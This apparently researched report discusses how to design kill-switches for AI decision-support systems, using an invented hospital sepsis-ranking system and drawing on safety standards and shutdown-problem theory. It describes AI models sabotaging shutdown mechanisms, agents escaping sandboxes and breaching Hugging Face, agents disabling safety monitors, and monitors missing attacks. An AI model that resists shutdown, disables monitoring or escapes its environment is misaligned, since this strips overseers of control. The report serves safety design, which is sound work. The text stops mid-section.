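# Kill-switches for AI decision-support systems: who can use them, how the AI is kept from them, and how their use is recorded

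## What is a kill-switch for an AI decision-support system, and what has to stop?

A kill-switch is a dedicated means of halting a machine or computer system quickly, separate from its ordinary controls. Refineries and chemical plants rely on such devices. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes recent proposals by American policymakers for a way to interrupt an AI system that is contributing to harm; a few of the proposals would let a government official order the interruption. Much of that debate concerns the companies that build the most capable models. Organisations that only use AI have a smaller version of the problem. Their software gives advice all day, and when the advice goes wrong, someone on the spot has to be able to stop both the advice and any action the software takes based on it.

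A decision-support system is software that gives people predictions, rankings or recommendations to act on, and sometimes has limited power to act itself. American law uses a narrower concept for medicine. The statutory passage that the law firm Hooper Lundy quotes covers software meant for "supporting or providing recommendations to a health care professional", who must be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently instead of relying primarily on it. That wording describes software that gives advice, but many systems also do some of the work themselves.

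*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the cautious end of the range. It is meant for operators at the particle-physics laboratory CERN who run the Fast Interaction Trigger, a detector that the ALICE experiment needs in order to take data. In the proposed pilot, a language model reads sensor data, alarm histories and approved manuals, then suggests what has gone wrong and what to try, but it cannot carry out any control action. A later stage would add "Quick Commands", which are pre-approved procedures such as resetting a particular group of circuit boards. The assistant would propose a command and show its low-level operations, the operator would have to confirm it, and a separate service would check the detector's state and block the command if a safety condition failed. The design also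 has the assistant text or e-mail experts when it detects an anomaly, so turning off even a version that cannot control the detector has to stop those messages.

### The hospital example

This report uses an invented hospital as its running example. The hospital's system both advises and acts. A data feed copies pulse, temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results from the patient records to a model, which a supplier runs on its own servers. For every ward patient, the model returns a score that estimates the risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). A program on a hospital server ranks the scores, and the ranking appears on a screen at the nurses' station. When a score passes a threshold, the same program orders blood tests from the laboratory without anyone's approval. The nurse in charge of the ward is the operator.

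A small gateway sits between that program and the ward, and every ranking and order has to pass through it. The gateway is the enforcement point, the non-AI component that lets the AI's output through or blocks it. Its job is simple, but its exact placement matters a good deal and takes some engineering.

An "AI component" is the model or any software whose behaviour the model's output can affect. The sorting and ordering program is conventional code, but it counts as an AI component because a high score makes it order a blood test. The gateway is not an AI component, because the scores don't affect whether it is open or shut.

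An invocation is one use of the kill-switch, from the nurse's command to the confirmed halt. The stop path is everything the command passes through between the nurse and the gateway.

When the nurse gives the command, both the system's orders and its ranking have to stop. Stopping the ranking is easier to get wrong, because a frozen screen still shows the last list, and a nurse coming on shift has no reason to doubt it. Withdrawing advice therefore means removing it from view and putting a plain notice in its place.

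### What an industrial emergency stop does

Machine builders worked out most of the basic rules before anyone wanted them for AI. ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), defines an emergency stop as a function that a single human action initiates to avert or reduce a hazard. The function must be available at all times and must override every other function in every operating mode, without impairing other protective functions such as fire suppression. The stop holds until a person deliberately resets it, which permits a restart but must not cause one.

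Most of this applies directly to the ward. One press shuts the gateway, whatever the program is doing. The ranking stays off until a person resets the switch. The press must not affect the ward's ordinary bedside alarms, because they are themselves protective functions.

ISO's requirement that a person be able to press the stop without considering the consequences is harder to satisfy. It is reasonable for a lathe, because a stationary lathe rarely hurts anybody. But when an AI that ranks patients on a ward is stopped, staff may notice a deteriorating patient an hour later than they would have. A nurse can press the stop without hesitating only if the hospital has already prepared a fallback and defined a safe state. The fallback is the procedure for carrying on the work without the AI, and the safe state is one in which the halted system and the work around it do no avoidable harm.

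ISO also treats the emergency stop as a complement to other safeguards, never a substitute for them. By that standard, a hospital could not excuse a badly tested model because it has a kill-switch.

A button's span of control, in the standard's terms, is how much of the machine it stops. The default is the whole machine. Designers may divide it among several buttons where stopping everything would create new hazards, provided that the user can see what each button covers. Code of China's *Safety of machinery*, an English text of the Chinese national standard with matching wording, suggests showing this with a pictogram or the button's location and advises against labels that people have to read. The hospital faces the same choice between a switch for one ward, which suits a fault in that ward's data feed, and a switch for the whole building, which suits a fault in the model. A nurse under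 pressure should not have to guess which switch is which.

A companion standard, IEC 60204-1 (IEC, 2016), classifies stops by what happens to the power supplied to a machine's actuators, the motors and cylinders that move it. In the hospital, the closest equivalent to actuator power is the open channel through the gateway, which allows a score to produce a list on a screen or lead to a patient's blood being drawn.

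- **Category 0** removes power immediately, and the machine comes to rest uncontrolled. In the hospital, the gateway closes the channel at once. An order halfway through may leave the laboratory expecting a sample that nobody on the ward knows about.
- **Category 1** keeps power on long enough to bring the machine to a controlled stop, then removes it. The gateway refuses new orders, completes or cancels the one in hand, replaces the ranking with a notice and then closes the channel.
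- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on. The ordering program receives an instruction to stop sending, while the channel stays open.

For an emergency stop, IEC allows category 0 or 1 and leaves the choice to a risk assessment. As an exception, power may stay on if cutting it would add risk, but the machine must then monitor its standstill and cut the power if the standstill fails. The robot maker Universal Robots uses both kinds of controlled stop. Its red emergency button triggers a category 1 stop, while a light curtain or safety scanner typically triggers a category 2 stop, which keeps drive power on and monitors the standstill.

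Category 2 is a poor fit for an AI emergency, because the halt would last only as long as the ordering program kept following the instruction, and that program acts on the model's output. It would do for a pause during maintenance. Of the other two, category 1 looks like the better default for the hospital, because an abrupt halt can itself cause harm. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous technology, points out that an abrupt halt at a chemical plant can set off the runaway reaction it was meant to prevent. An orphaned blood test is much less serious, but tidying up takes only a second or two. If the program is sending out hundreds of wrong orders, the gateway should skip the tidying and close.

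Neither category requires switching off the electricity. Under a note in the IEC standard, it can be enough to remove the power that generates a torque or force, for example by declutching. By the same reasoning, the gateway can close while the model keeps computing scores that nobody receives. Investigators may find those scores useful later.

### Why there is rarely one plug to pull

Hall put the question to several specialists in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, and their answers seem to conflict. Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI contrasted AI with a factory, where "one big switch" shuts off all the machines. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND called a local cut-off "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, but thought a global one almost impossible. The hospital's case is local, so there is a cable to unplug, but it is difficult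 to know which one it is and what will keep running afterwards.

Perez explains the difficulty by separating the model from the program that runs it. A model asked to send an e-mail only outputs a request, which a program with access to a mail account must then carry out. The model and the program usually run on different firms' servers. Perez counts at least six places where someone could halt such a system. The table lists these places for the hospital.

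| Site of the halt | Who typically controls it | What the halt achieves | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The model's supplier | No new scores | The program can still act on scores it has already received |
| Interfaces to tools and services | The hospital | No order reaches the laboratory and no ranking reaches the screen | The model keeps scoring; the program may retry or find another route |
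| The program's server | The hospital or its cloud operator | Sorting and ordering stop | The model still serves its other customers; the program can start again on another machine |
| The model's servers | The model's supplier | The model answers no requests | The program keeps running, with orders already issued |
| The chips beneath the model | Chip maker or regulator | Withholds computing power | Chips already in use: export controls govern who acquires them, not how they run |
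| The power supply | Electricity company or data centre | The equipment goes dark | Everything already sent elsewhere; the logs may be corrupted |

No row in the table gives a complete stop, and the nurse can use few of the options. Feldgoise and colleagues note that whoever has technical control at a given level may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. They also distinguish narrow interventions from broad ones. Disconnecting one chip and disconnecting a data centre are both hardware interventions, but the second also cuts off many uninvolved users. If the sepsis supplier shut down its servers to help one ward, every other hospital that uses the model would also lose its scores.

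The interface is therefore the natural place for the hospital's main halt. The hospital controls the interface and can close it without disturbing anyone else, and it is where a score becomes an action. But closing it stops the program's output only if the output has no other route. If the program can also e-mail the doctor on call, for example, the e-mails will continue. Shutting down the program's server is a sensible second step. Cutting the power should come last, partly because it can destroy the logs needed to find out what went wrong.

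The chip row may change. Nitzberg suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. Engineers call such a control fail-closed, meaning that the AI's output is blocked when the control is broken or unreachable. Perez notes that process plants commonly use the same principle, so that a loss of power or signal moves the plant towards its safe state. A hospital can do this without special chips by building the gateway to stay open only while it receives a steady signal from the switch. A cut cable then has the same effect as pressing the switch.

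Stopping the system at any of the six sites does not undo what it has already done. Perez calls this the blind spot of stop, which includes messages already sent, orders placed and records changed. On the ward, the tests that the program ordered two minutes before someone pressed the switch are still in the laboratory's queue, and a nurse may be walking to bed 12 because it was at the top of the list. Someone has to trace those effects and decide by hand what to do about each one.

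### What the switch has to withstand

The most common problem is probably a faulty AI that does not resist being stopped. For example, the laboratory might change the unit in which it reports a result, causing the model to rank healthy patients first. The kill-switch can also fail if it shares a component with the part that failed. If the AI has to be stopped because its server is overloaded, and the stop command runs through the same server, the command will be delayed too.

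An AI may also work against the stop. Perez reports artificial experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some leading language models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, some of them in up to 97% of runs. In a benchmark of realistic and harmless situations, which Perez also cites, the rate of misbehaviour for resisting shutdown was roughly 16%, among the lowest of the motives tested. How much this should worry the hospital depends on the kind of model that produces the score. A model that can only return one number per patient has very little ability to resist. A language model with access to other software has more, and since the supplier could switch to one in an update, it is prudent to design for the more capable kind.

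Outsiders may attack the switch itself. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. According to Perez, it was meant to reprogram the safety controllers, which bring the plant to a safe state, and was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An intruder in the hospital's network might want to disable the stop, or to use it to switch off the sepsis ranking on every ward at once.

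Staff can also operate a switch when they shouldn't, by accident or on purpose. OSHA, the American workplace-safety agency, describes an accident in which a worker knocked a power switch while a colleague was servicing a robot, and the robot's arm struck the colleague's hand. OSHA lists a switch that was too easy to reach among the possible causes. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority at first kept quiet about the stop buttons on its escalators for fear of pranksters, and put up prominent signs only after an escalator had caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. A hospital employee with a grudge or a mistake to hide could misuse a switch deliberately and do more harm than a prankster.

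These threats pull the design in different directions, and they lead to three requirements.

Only authorised people can invoke the switch. They usually do so in an authenticated session, a period in which the system treats commands as coming from a person whose identity it has checked. Without this check, anyone who reaches the control or impersonates an authorised person can turn off the ward's early warnings. In one case that Perez cites, an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator's rights to a stranger who had only changed a display name to match the owner's. The requirement is hard to reconcile with the industrial button, which works for whoever is nearest, and a check that takes too long defeats the switch's purpose.

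The AI must not be able to invoke the kill-switch or disable it. Otherwise, the system that people may need to stop controls whether and when it stops. Non-invocability means that no AI component can trigger the switch, directly or through another program. Preventing the AI from invoking or disabling the switch is easier if the stop command travels out-of-band, on a channel that the AI component neither reads nor writes. These requirements still allow an automatic trip, in which an independent device or program triggers a halt when a preset condition is met, such as ten minutes without data from the feed.

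Every use of the kill-switch leaves a record in a tamper-evident log, where later alteration or deletion can be detected. Without such a log, the hospital cannot establish afterwards whether a nurse, a fault or an intruder turned the ranking off. Perez finds the same problem even with escalators, where anyone may press the stop button and it can be impossible to trace who did.

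## Why should the AI be unable to press the switch, as well as unable to block it?

Most people readily accept that an AI should be unable to block its own kill-switch. It should also be unable to press the switch, because an unwarranted press can do harm. If the hospital's sepsis program could detect a fault in itself, letting it press the switch might save time, but the ward would lose its early warnings while the ranking was off. Perez makes the same point about escalators, where an unwarranted press can injure riders because the stop takes effect at once.

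The simplest risk is that a bug in the ordering program could send the stop command when nothing is wrong, causing an accidental outage. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, have already caused an outage by accident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how heavy use by the company's own research agents brought down an internal store of software packages in July 2026.

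Someone could also trick the AI into pressing the switch. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as the same kind of text, so a sentence planted in a nursing note may act as a command. In the incident OpenAI describes, agents under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent did not run unauthorised code there until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A model that accepts a go-ahead from an unknown source could also accept an order to halt. The hospital's current model reads only numbers, which makes this attack difficult, but a later version might read the notes too.

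An AI that can stop itself can also keep its failures out of the statistics. Suppose the ranking would go badly wrong on 10 shifts in every 100, and the AI takes itself offline on 8 of those. Auditors would find 2 bad shifts among the 92 they could examine and put the failure rate at about 2% instead of 10%. This could happen without anyone intending it, if one version of the model tends to halt on hard cases and the supplier keeps whichever version scores best.

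If the AI could press the switch, the log would also be less reliable as evidence of who used it. An entry showing that the ranking stopped at 03:12 proves that a person decided to stop it only if no program could have produced the same entry.

### How a reason to press arises

These risks can arise even if the AI pursues no goals of its own. Theorists have also studied AIs that do, and they find that designers can give such an AI a reason to press the switch as easily as a reason to block it. In this literature, an agent "prefers" one outcome to another if its behaviour fits that description, whether or not it has feelings.

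*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gave the problem its usual form. The paper calls an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or turn it off, and lists five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button and otherwise do its job. It should have no incentive to prevent a press, and no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it. Any agents it builds should obey the button too.

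The two requirements about incentives are in tension, as an example with invented numbers shows. An agent earns 10 points for its normal work if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it earns a different number of points for shutting down. The chance of a press is 50%, but the agent can interfere to lower it to 10% or raise it to 90%. Interfering takes effort, which reduces the points for normal work from 10 to 9. The table gives the average points for each course of action.

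| Points for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | **8.3** | 2.7 |
| 10 | **10.0** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

An agent does best by preventing a press if shutdown is rewarded too little, and by causing one if it is rewarded too much. Soares and colleagues prove both results for their general model and regard the second as potentially very dangerous. An agent that cannot reach the button might do harm on purpose to make people press it.

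Matching the two payoffs removes the problem in the middle row, but the agent's expected payoff changes as it works, so it can still stand to lose from a shutdown after a windfall or gain from one after a setback. A proposed fix called utility indifference therefore keeps adjusting the shutdown payoff to equal what the agent would have expected to receive if nobody had pressed the switch.

Soares and colleagues use a coin toss to show how an agent can come to press its own shutdown button. The agent earns 10 points if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The agent can also build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, an unpressed button always means heads, which is worth 10. The adjusted payoff for a press has to match the payoff for no press, so a press is worth 10 as well. The agent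 therefore builds the arm and shuts itself down whenever the coin lands tails. A sepsis model that took itself offline on shifts when it was performing badly would be doing much the same thing.

"Corrigibility" (2015) suggests that a different way of calculating the payoff might fix this. It offers less hope of fixing another fault, which is that an agent with the adjusted payoff will not accept even a slight inconvenience to make sure that the machines it builds also obey the button. The paper reports that no design known at the time met all five requirements.

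### Agents that learn from interruptions

An agent can also pick up these habits by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, software tries out actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) describes a robot whose operator sometimes has to stop it with a big red button. In one trial, the robot happens to block the way to the button. That trial runs longer and earns more reward, so the robot becomes more likely to block the way again. It can learn this without any information about the button, just as it would learn to lock a door if locked doors led to longer trials.

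Designers can give the robot extra reward to make up for what it loses when someone interrupts it, but too much gives it a reason to seek interruption. Orseau and Armstrong, who introduced the red-button problem in 2016, proved that designers can instead change the learning rule so that whatever follows an interruption does not affect the value the robot assigns to its earlier situations. According to Riedl and Harrison, this works only if a new setting in the rule relaxes slowly enough, and engineers have to find out by experiment how slowly it must relax.

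Riedl and Harrison propose a different solution. Pressing the button would disconnect the robot's software from the real world and connect it to a simulation, where it would go on earning reward as before. This too can give the robot a reason to press the button. If the task is easier in the simulation, the robot may learn to interrupt itself to get there.

The paper's own small experiment is reassuring for the hospital. An agent trained in a simple grid world for 10,000 trials without interruption earned 9,967 points per trial. When a simulated human then began to use the button, the agent's total fell to 5,655. It did not disable the button, since it had finished learning before the interruptions began. The sepsis model is in a similar position if the supplier trains it before installation and then leaves it fixed. The problem could return if the supplier later retrained it with a reward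 that depended on how long it stayed in service.

### Thornley's three theorems

Soares and colleagues assumed that an agent adds up points and maximises the total. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, reaches a similar result from weaker assumptions. An agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. The first theorem states that it will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, and will reliably try to cause one if it prefers the outcome in which someone presses it. Six conditions have to hold:

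- The agent's preference between two prospects does not change when other options become available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead and predicts what it would do after each possible action.
- It does not care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.
- When it is indifferent between two prospects, shifting probability from one to the other makes no difference to it.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
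- It prefers A to B exactly when it would rather have a higher chance of getting A instead of B.

This theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the second theorem suggests that a useful agent will rarely be so neutral. The second theorem assumes the first and fifth conditions plus completeness, which means that the agent either prefers one of any two prospects or regards them as exactly equal. In Thornley's example, an agent can discover zero to five facts in either a short life that ends in shutdown or a long one, and it prefers more facts to fewer for lives of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the agent can be neutral about at most 6 of them. It has a preference in the other 30 or more, and so a reason to influence the button.

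Interfering with a button usually takes time and effort, but the third theorem shows that this may not deter a patient agent. The theorem assumes completeness, the two conditions carried over, and that the agent is indifferent between two histories if they match in what it achieves at each step and in when the shutdown comes. It also assumes some patience, meaning that the agent will accept less now for more later. Suppose that the agent would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 at this one. Under these conditions, and if a final step without discoveries makes no difference to it, the agent will give up all 50 to prevent a shutdown at the next step. If it prefers shutdown, patience makes it willing to give up discoveries to get the button pressed. More patient agents will give up more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

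The third condition looks the easiest to break, since a developer could train the agent to dislike tampering. Thornley doubts that this would give much assurance, because the agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering that came up in training, or its dislike might give way when enough was at stake. Thornley is more interested in breaking completeness, so that the agent has no preference between a shorter life and a longer one but does not regard them as exactly equal either. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) requires that blocking a shutdown always be a worse choice for the AI than complying when it has been told to shut down, and that causing a shutdown always be the worse choice when it has not.

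Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that these arguments support the fears for humanity's survival that people have based on them. One of his objections is that what an agent prefers in general can differ from what it prefers once someone has made a request. A dog would rather eat something foul it has found in the street, but it drops it when its owner asks. An AI with a similar disposition would shut down when told to, and would have no reason to make anyone give that instruction. Thorstad also argues that researchers' technical solutions to the shutdown problem make models perform considerably worse.

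The hospital can instead give the sepsis program no route to the switch, which does not reduce the model's performance. Thornley gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from Google's DeepMind. MuZero does not know that people could shut it down and cannot stop them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. Without a route to the switch, the sepsis program's preferences would matter as little. Soares and colleagues would regard this as second best. They think it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a clever enough system may find a way round. That seems right for developers of the most capable models. But a hospital that buys its model from a supplier can check its own network for routes to the switch, whereas it has no means of inspecting the model's incentives.

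### The off-switch game

A better-known result, from "The Off-Switch Game" (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017), seems to support the opposite conclusion. In the game, an AI has a proposal and can act on it, switch itself off, or defer to a person, who will either let it proceed or switch it off. The AI is trying to do what the person wants but is unsure what that is.

Suppose the proposal is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the AI defers to a person who always judges correctly, the good proposal goes ahead and the bad one does not, which is worth 6. A person who errs with probability *e* will sometimes block the good proposal and sometimes allow the bad one, and the value of deferring becomes

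0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

Deferring beats acting as long as the person's error rate, *e*, is below 0.4. Deferring is worth 5 if the person is wrong one time in ten, but only 1 if the person is wrong half the time, so in the second case the AI does better by acting. When the possible gain and loss are equal, deferring is the best of the three options only if *e* is lower than both the chance that the proposal is good and the chance that it is bad. An AI that is certain its proposal is worth +10 gains nothing by deferring, and it loses some value if the person ever makes mistakes.

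The game can give an AI a reason to press its own off-switch, although it is usually presented as a reason for optimism because an AI that is unsure of itself will leave the switch alone. If the chance of a good proposal is 0.3, acting is worth −4, switching off is still worth 0, and deferring is worth 3 − 10*e*. An AI that believes the nurse on duty is wrong 35% of the time values deferring at −0.5, so it switches itself off. But the nurse's real error rate may be 10%, in which case deferring would have been worth 2. An AI with access to the switch therefore acts on its own estimate of the staff's competence, which may be unknown to everyone on the ward.

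The game also assumes that the AI is trying to serve the person. Soares and colleagues give an example in which that assumption is slightly wrong and uncertainty fails to help. Programmers tell an AI to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and assume they can express dissatisfaction if it behaves alarmingly. The AI is unsure what satisfies people, so it investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people.

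### What tests of real models add

Schlatter and colleagues found that some leading language models interfered with their own shutdown. Thorstad considers the study the most comprehensive of its kind, but gives several reasons for caution in interpreting it. It was a single study of a single task, and nothing in the task could cause significant harm. A prompt telling the models to comply cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4, so most of the remaining resistance came from one of the thirteen models. A team at DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by making the instruction clearer, and separately by explaining the reason for the shutdown.

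Those models are no longer the newest, but newer ones cannot be counted on to behave better. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had switched off or weakened safety monitoring during coding jobs, and that it had no satisfying explanation (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, The Korea Times, 2026).

Schlatter and colleagues measured how often models avoid a shutdown, but not how often they would cause one. The case for making an AI unable to press its own switch rests on theory and on isolated incidents, such as one Perez recounts in which an agent shut itself down at a stranger's request.

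### Making shutdown the goal

The philosophers Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose instead building AI whose only final goal is its own shutdown. Such an AI would have no reason to resist the switch, and it could still do useful work if people kept the switch out of its reach until it had finished a task. The main attraction is that the design contains a tripwire. An AI capable enough to escape human control would use its freedom to press the switch, so people would lose a machine instead of facing a dangerous one.

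An AI that values shutdown highly has a reason to frighten people into pressing the switch. Goldstein and Robinson consider this problem less serious than Soares and colleagues do.

The design is more attractive when an escape would do much more harm than an unexpected stop. A very capable agent with access to the open internet could cause a disaster if it escaped, while an unexpected stop might lose a day's work. A sepsis-ranking model could do little damage if it escaped, but the ward relies on it every hour, so a model that took every chance to stop would be a bad one. If the supplier still wanted this kind of tripwire, it could give the model a separate off-button on the supplier's servers. The ward would then see a supplier fault when the model pressed it, and only people would be able to press the nurse's switch.

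Thorstad's objection to the ban is more limited. When he restates the shutdown problem, he leaves out the requirement that an AI should not cause requests for its own shutdown, because he sees nothing wrong with an AI encouraging people to stop it when its actions would lead to catastrophe. Non-invocability allows such encouragement, as long as the AI only tells a person and leaves the decision to them.

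### Are people too slow?

A more practical objection is that a human decision may come too late, and OpenAI aims to stop relying on one in severe cases. In its account of the Hugging Face incident, dated 26 August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was building monitoring systems with graded responses, "with the end goal of having fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". It repeated this aim to members of Congress on 2 September, according to *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026).

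The procedure OpenAI described in August still relied on people. Automated monitors read its models' written reasoning and actions, and page staff when something looks dangerous. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the company is working on a way to terminate an evaluation automatically if the paged staff do not respond quickly.

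The Hugging Face incident is weaker support for automatic shutdown than it may appear. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Staff could have spent half an hour checking the alert and still had more than a day to stop the agents. But those monitors were not running on the relevant evaluations in July. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents using an improvised message board, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about it. A faster switch would not have helped with either failure.

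The argument is stronger where harm builds up within seconds. Suppose the hospital's program rescores 600 patients every five minutes. If the laboratory changes the unit of a result at two in the morning, hundreds of patients could cross the threshold in the next round, and the program would order blood tests for all of them before the nurse noticed, so only a machine could stop it in time.

Engineers in other fields have long used machines for such stops. In a chemical plant, a trip typically has its own pressure sensor, controller and valve, separate from the equipment that runs the process. If the pressure passes a fixed limit, the valve moves automatically. A watchdog timer does a similar job inside a computer. The running program has to keep resetting a counter. If the program hangs, the counter runs out and a circuit restarts the processor or cuts its output. In both cases, people decide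 beforehand what condition will cause a stop, and a simple device only checks whether that condition has been met.

These devices leave the AI unable to press the switch only if it does not control what they measure. A trip that shuts the gateway after ten minutes without data from the patient records passes this test, because the AI does not run the data feed. A watchdog that the ordering program has to keep resetting fails, because the program could halt the system by not resetting it. A trip that acts when the program sends more than forty orders in ten minutes also fails, strictly speaking, because the program can set it off by sending forty-one.

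The hospital would still be wise to have the limit on orders, but it should not connect that limit to the kill-switch. The limit can trigger a separate halt that stops the orders, leaves the ranking on the screen and appears in the log under its own name. An AI could then cause a stop only by doing what the limit is meant to prevent, and nobody would mistake that stop for a nurse's decision.

### Can another AI do the watching?

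Pressure is easy to measure and has a known safe limit. It is much harder to tell whether a ranking of patients has become subtly wrong, so developers use a second AI as the monitor. Under this report's definition, a monitor that reads another model's output is an AI component, because that output can affect what the monitor does. A strict designer would therefore give it no access to the kill-switch. The evidence on how well such monitors work supports this approach.

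Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested its monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, running each one 10 times. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all 10 trials and caught only 8 of the 40 every time. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several further weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

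Unlike a pressure sensor on a boiler, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning also depends on the model to write that reasoning down faithfully. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) mentions research, some of it from Anthropic, showing that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's actual goals. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that monitors are substantially worse at following this model's reasoning than that of earlier models.

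False alarms matter just as much on a ward. A monitor that checks the ranking every five minutes makes 288 checks a day. If it raised one false alarm per 1,000 checks, an automatic stop would turn off a ranking that was working properly about every three and a half days. Requiring alarms from two monitors at once would reduce that to once in nine or ten years if their mistakes were independent. But two language models trained on much the same text probably make many of the same mistakes, and the same misleading sentence might mislead both.

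An AI monitor can still alert a person or hold up a single action without being able to stop the whole system. OpenAI uses its monitors to alert people. In a September training incident that Business Today also describes, the monitoring flagged a breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, a second model can review requests that need special permissions and either block a risky one or ask the user to confirm it. The hospital could similarly let a monitor delay a suspicious blood test. If the monitor is wrong, one patient's test is late, but the ranking stays up.

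OpenAI's plan to terminate an evaluation when nobody answers the page suits the hospital less well. An interrupted evaluation can usually restart the next day. If the hospital copied the plan in full, a false alarm at night could shut off the early warnings while the nurse was busy with one patient and less able to watch the others. It seems better to stop the automatic orders after an unanswered alarm but leave the ranking on the screen with a warning.

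### Declining to advise and asking for a stop

An AI with no access to the switch can still withhold advice when it has no basis for it. If a laboratory result for the patient in bed 12 is missing, the model should be able to return no score for that patient and continue ranking the others. The screen should show bed 12 as unscored.

OpenAI now trains its models to do something similar, rewarding them for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It had good reason to after the July incident. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation that led to the break-in, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some turned to increasingly risky methods.

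If the model declines to score any patients, the ward loses its ranking just as if someone had pressed the switch. No design can force a model to produce useful output, but the gateway can make the failure visible. For example, when more than a fifth of patients have no score, the gateway could replace the list with a notice and log a fault in the model.

The AI may also ask a person to stop the whole system. Thorstad would allow this kind of encouragement, but by Thornley's definition it could count as trying to cause a press, and an AI with a reason to seek shutdown might exaggerate. The hospital can limit this risk by restricting what the request can contain. The AI could choose from a short list of faults and attach the data behind its choice, without adding an argument of its own. If it reports that the laboratory's units have changed since two o'clock, the nurse can open one patient's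 results, compare the units with the previous day's and decide whether to press.

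## How is the switch put out of the AI's reach?

Keeping the switch out of the AI's reach means controlling what the model's output can affect. Computer security has dealt with this kind of problem since the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, identified the hardest threat as a malicious user who has a legitimate account and can run programs on the machine. Guards and locked doors do not stop someone who already has access. The sepsis program has similar access to the hospital's network, because it needs an account and a connection to do its work.

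### The reference monitor and related principles

The study proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device against a list of what the first program may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, run on every attempt, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. If it were too large for that, nobody could establish that it is tamper-proof and always runs.

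Anderson used GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, running on a Honeywell computer, to show how a design can fall short. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that check whenever the operating system was acting for the user. This left the checking to the operating system, which, with its supporting software, contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to verify. Testers had already broken into it several times.

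The hospital's gateway should therefore be simple software. It needs a record of whether it is open and which kinds of message may pass, but no built-in medical knowledge.

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out design principles that are still in use. Under least privilege, every program gets only the rights its job requires. The ordering program has to submit rankings and orders, so it gets those two rights. Under complete mediation, the system checks every access, including those made during start-up, recovery and maintenance. It also does not automatically rely on the saved result of an earlier check, because someone may have withdrawn the permission since.

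Fail-safe defaults mean that the system refuses anything nobody has expressly permitted. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because someone on the ward will soon complain if the gateway wrongly refuses a message, but a message it wrongly lets through may go unnoticed. If the supplier's next update made the program e-mail the doctor on call, a gateway that blocks only listed messages would let the e-mails out, while one that passes only listed messages would hold them until someone at the hospital added them to the list.

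The same reasoning supports a gateway that fails closed, meaning that it blocks the AI's ranking when it breaks. The drawback is that a ward can lose the ranking when nothing else is wrong. But staff will notice a missing ranking within minutes and can turn to the fallback, whereas they might not discover a gateway that had jammed open until they needed to close it.

### Stops that a program has to obey

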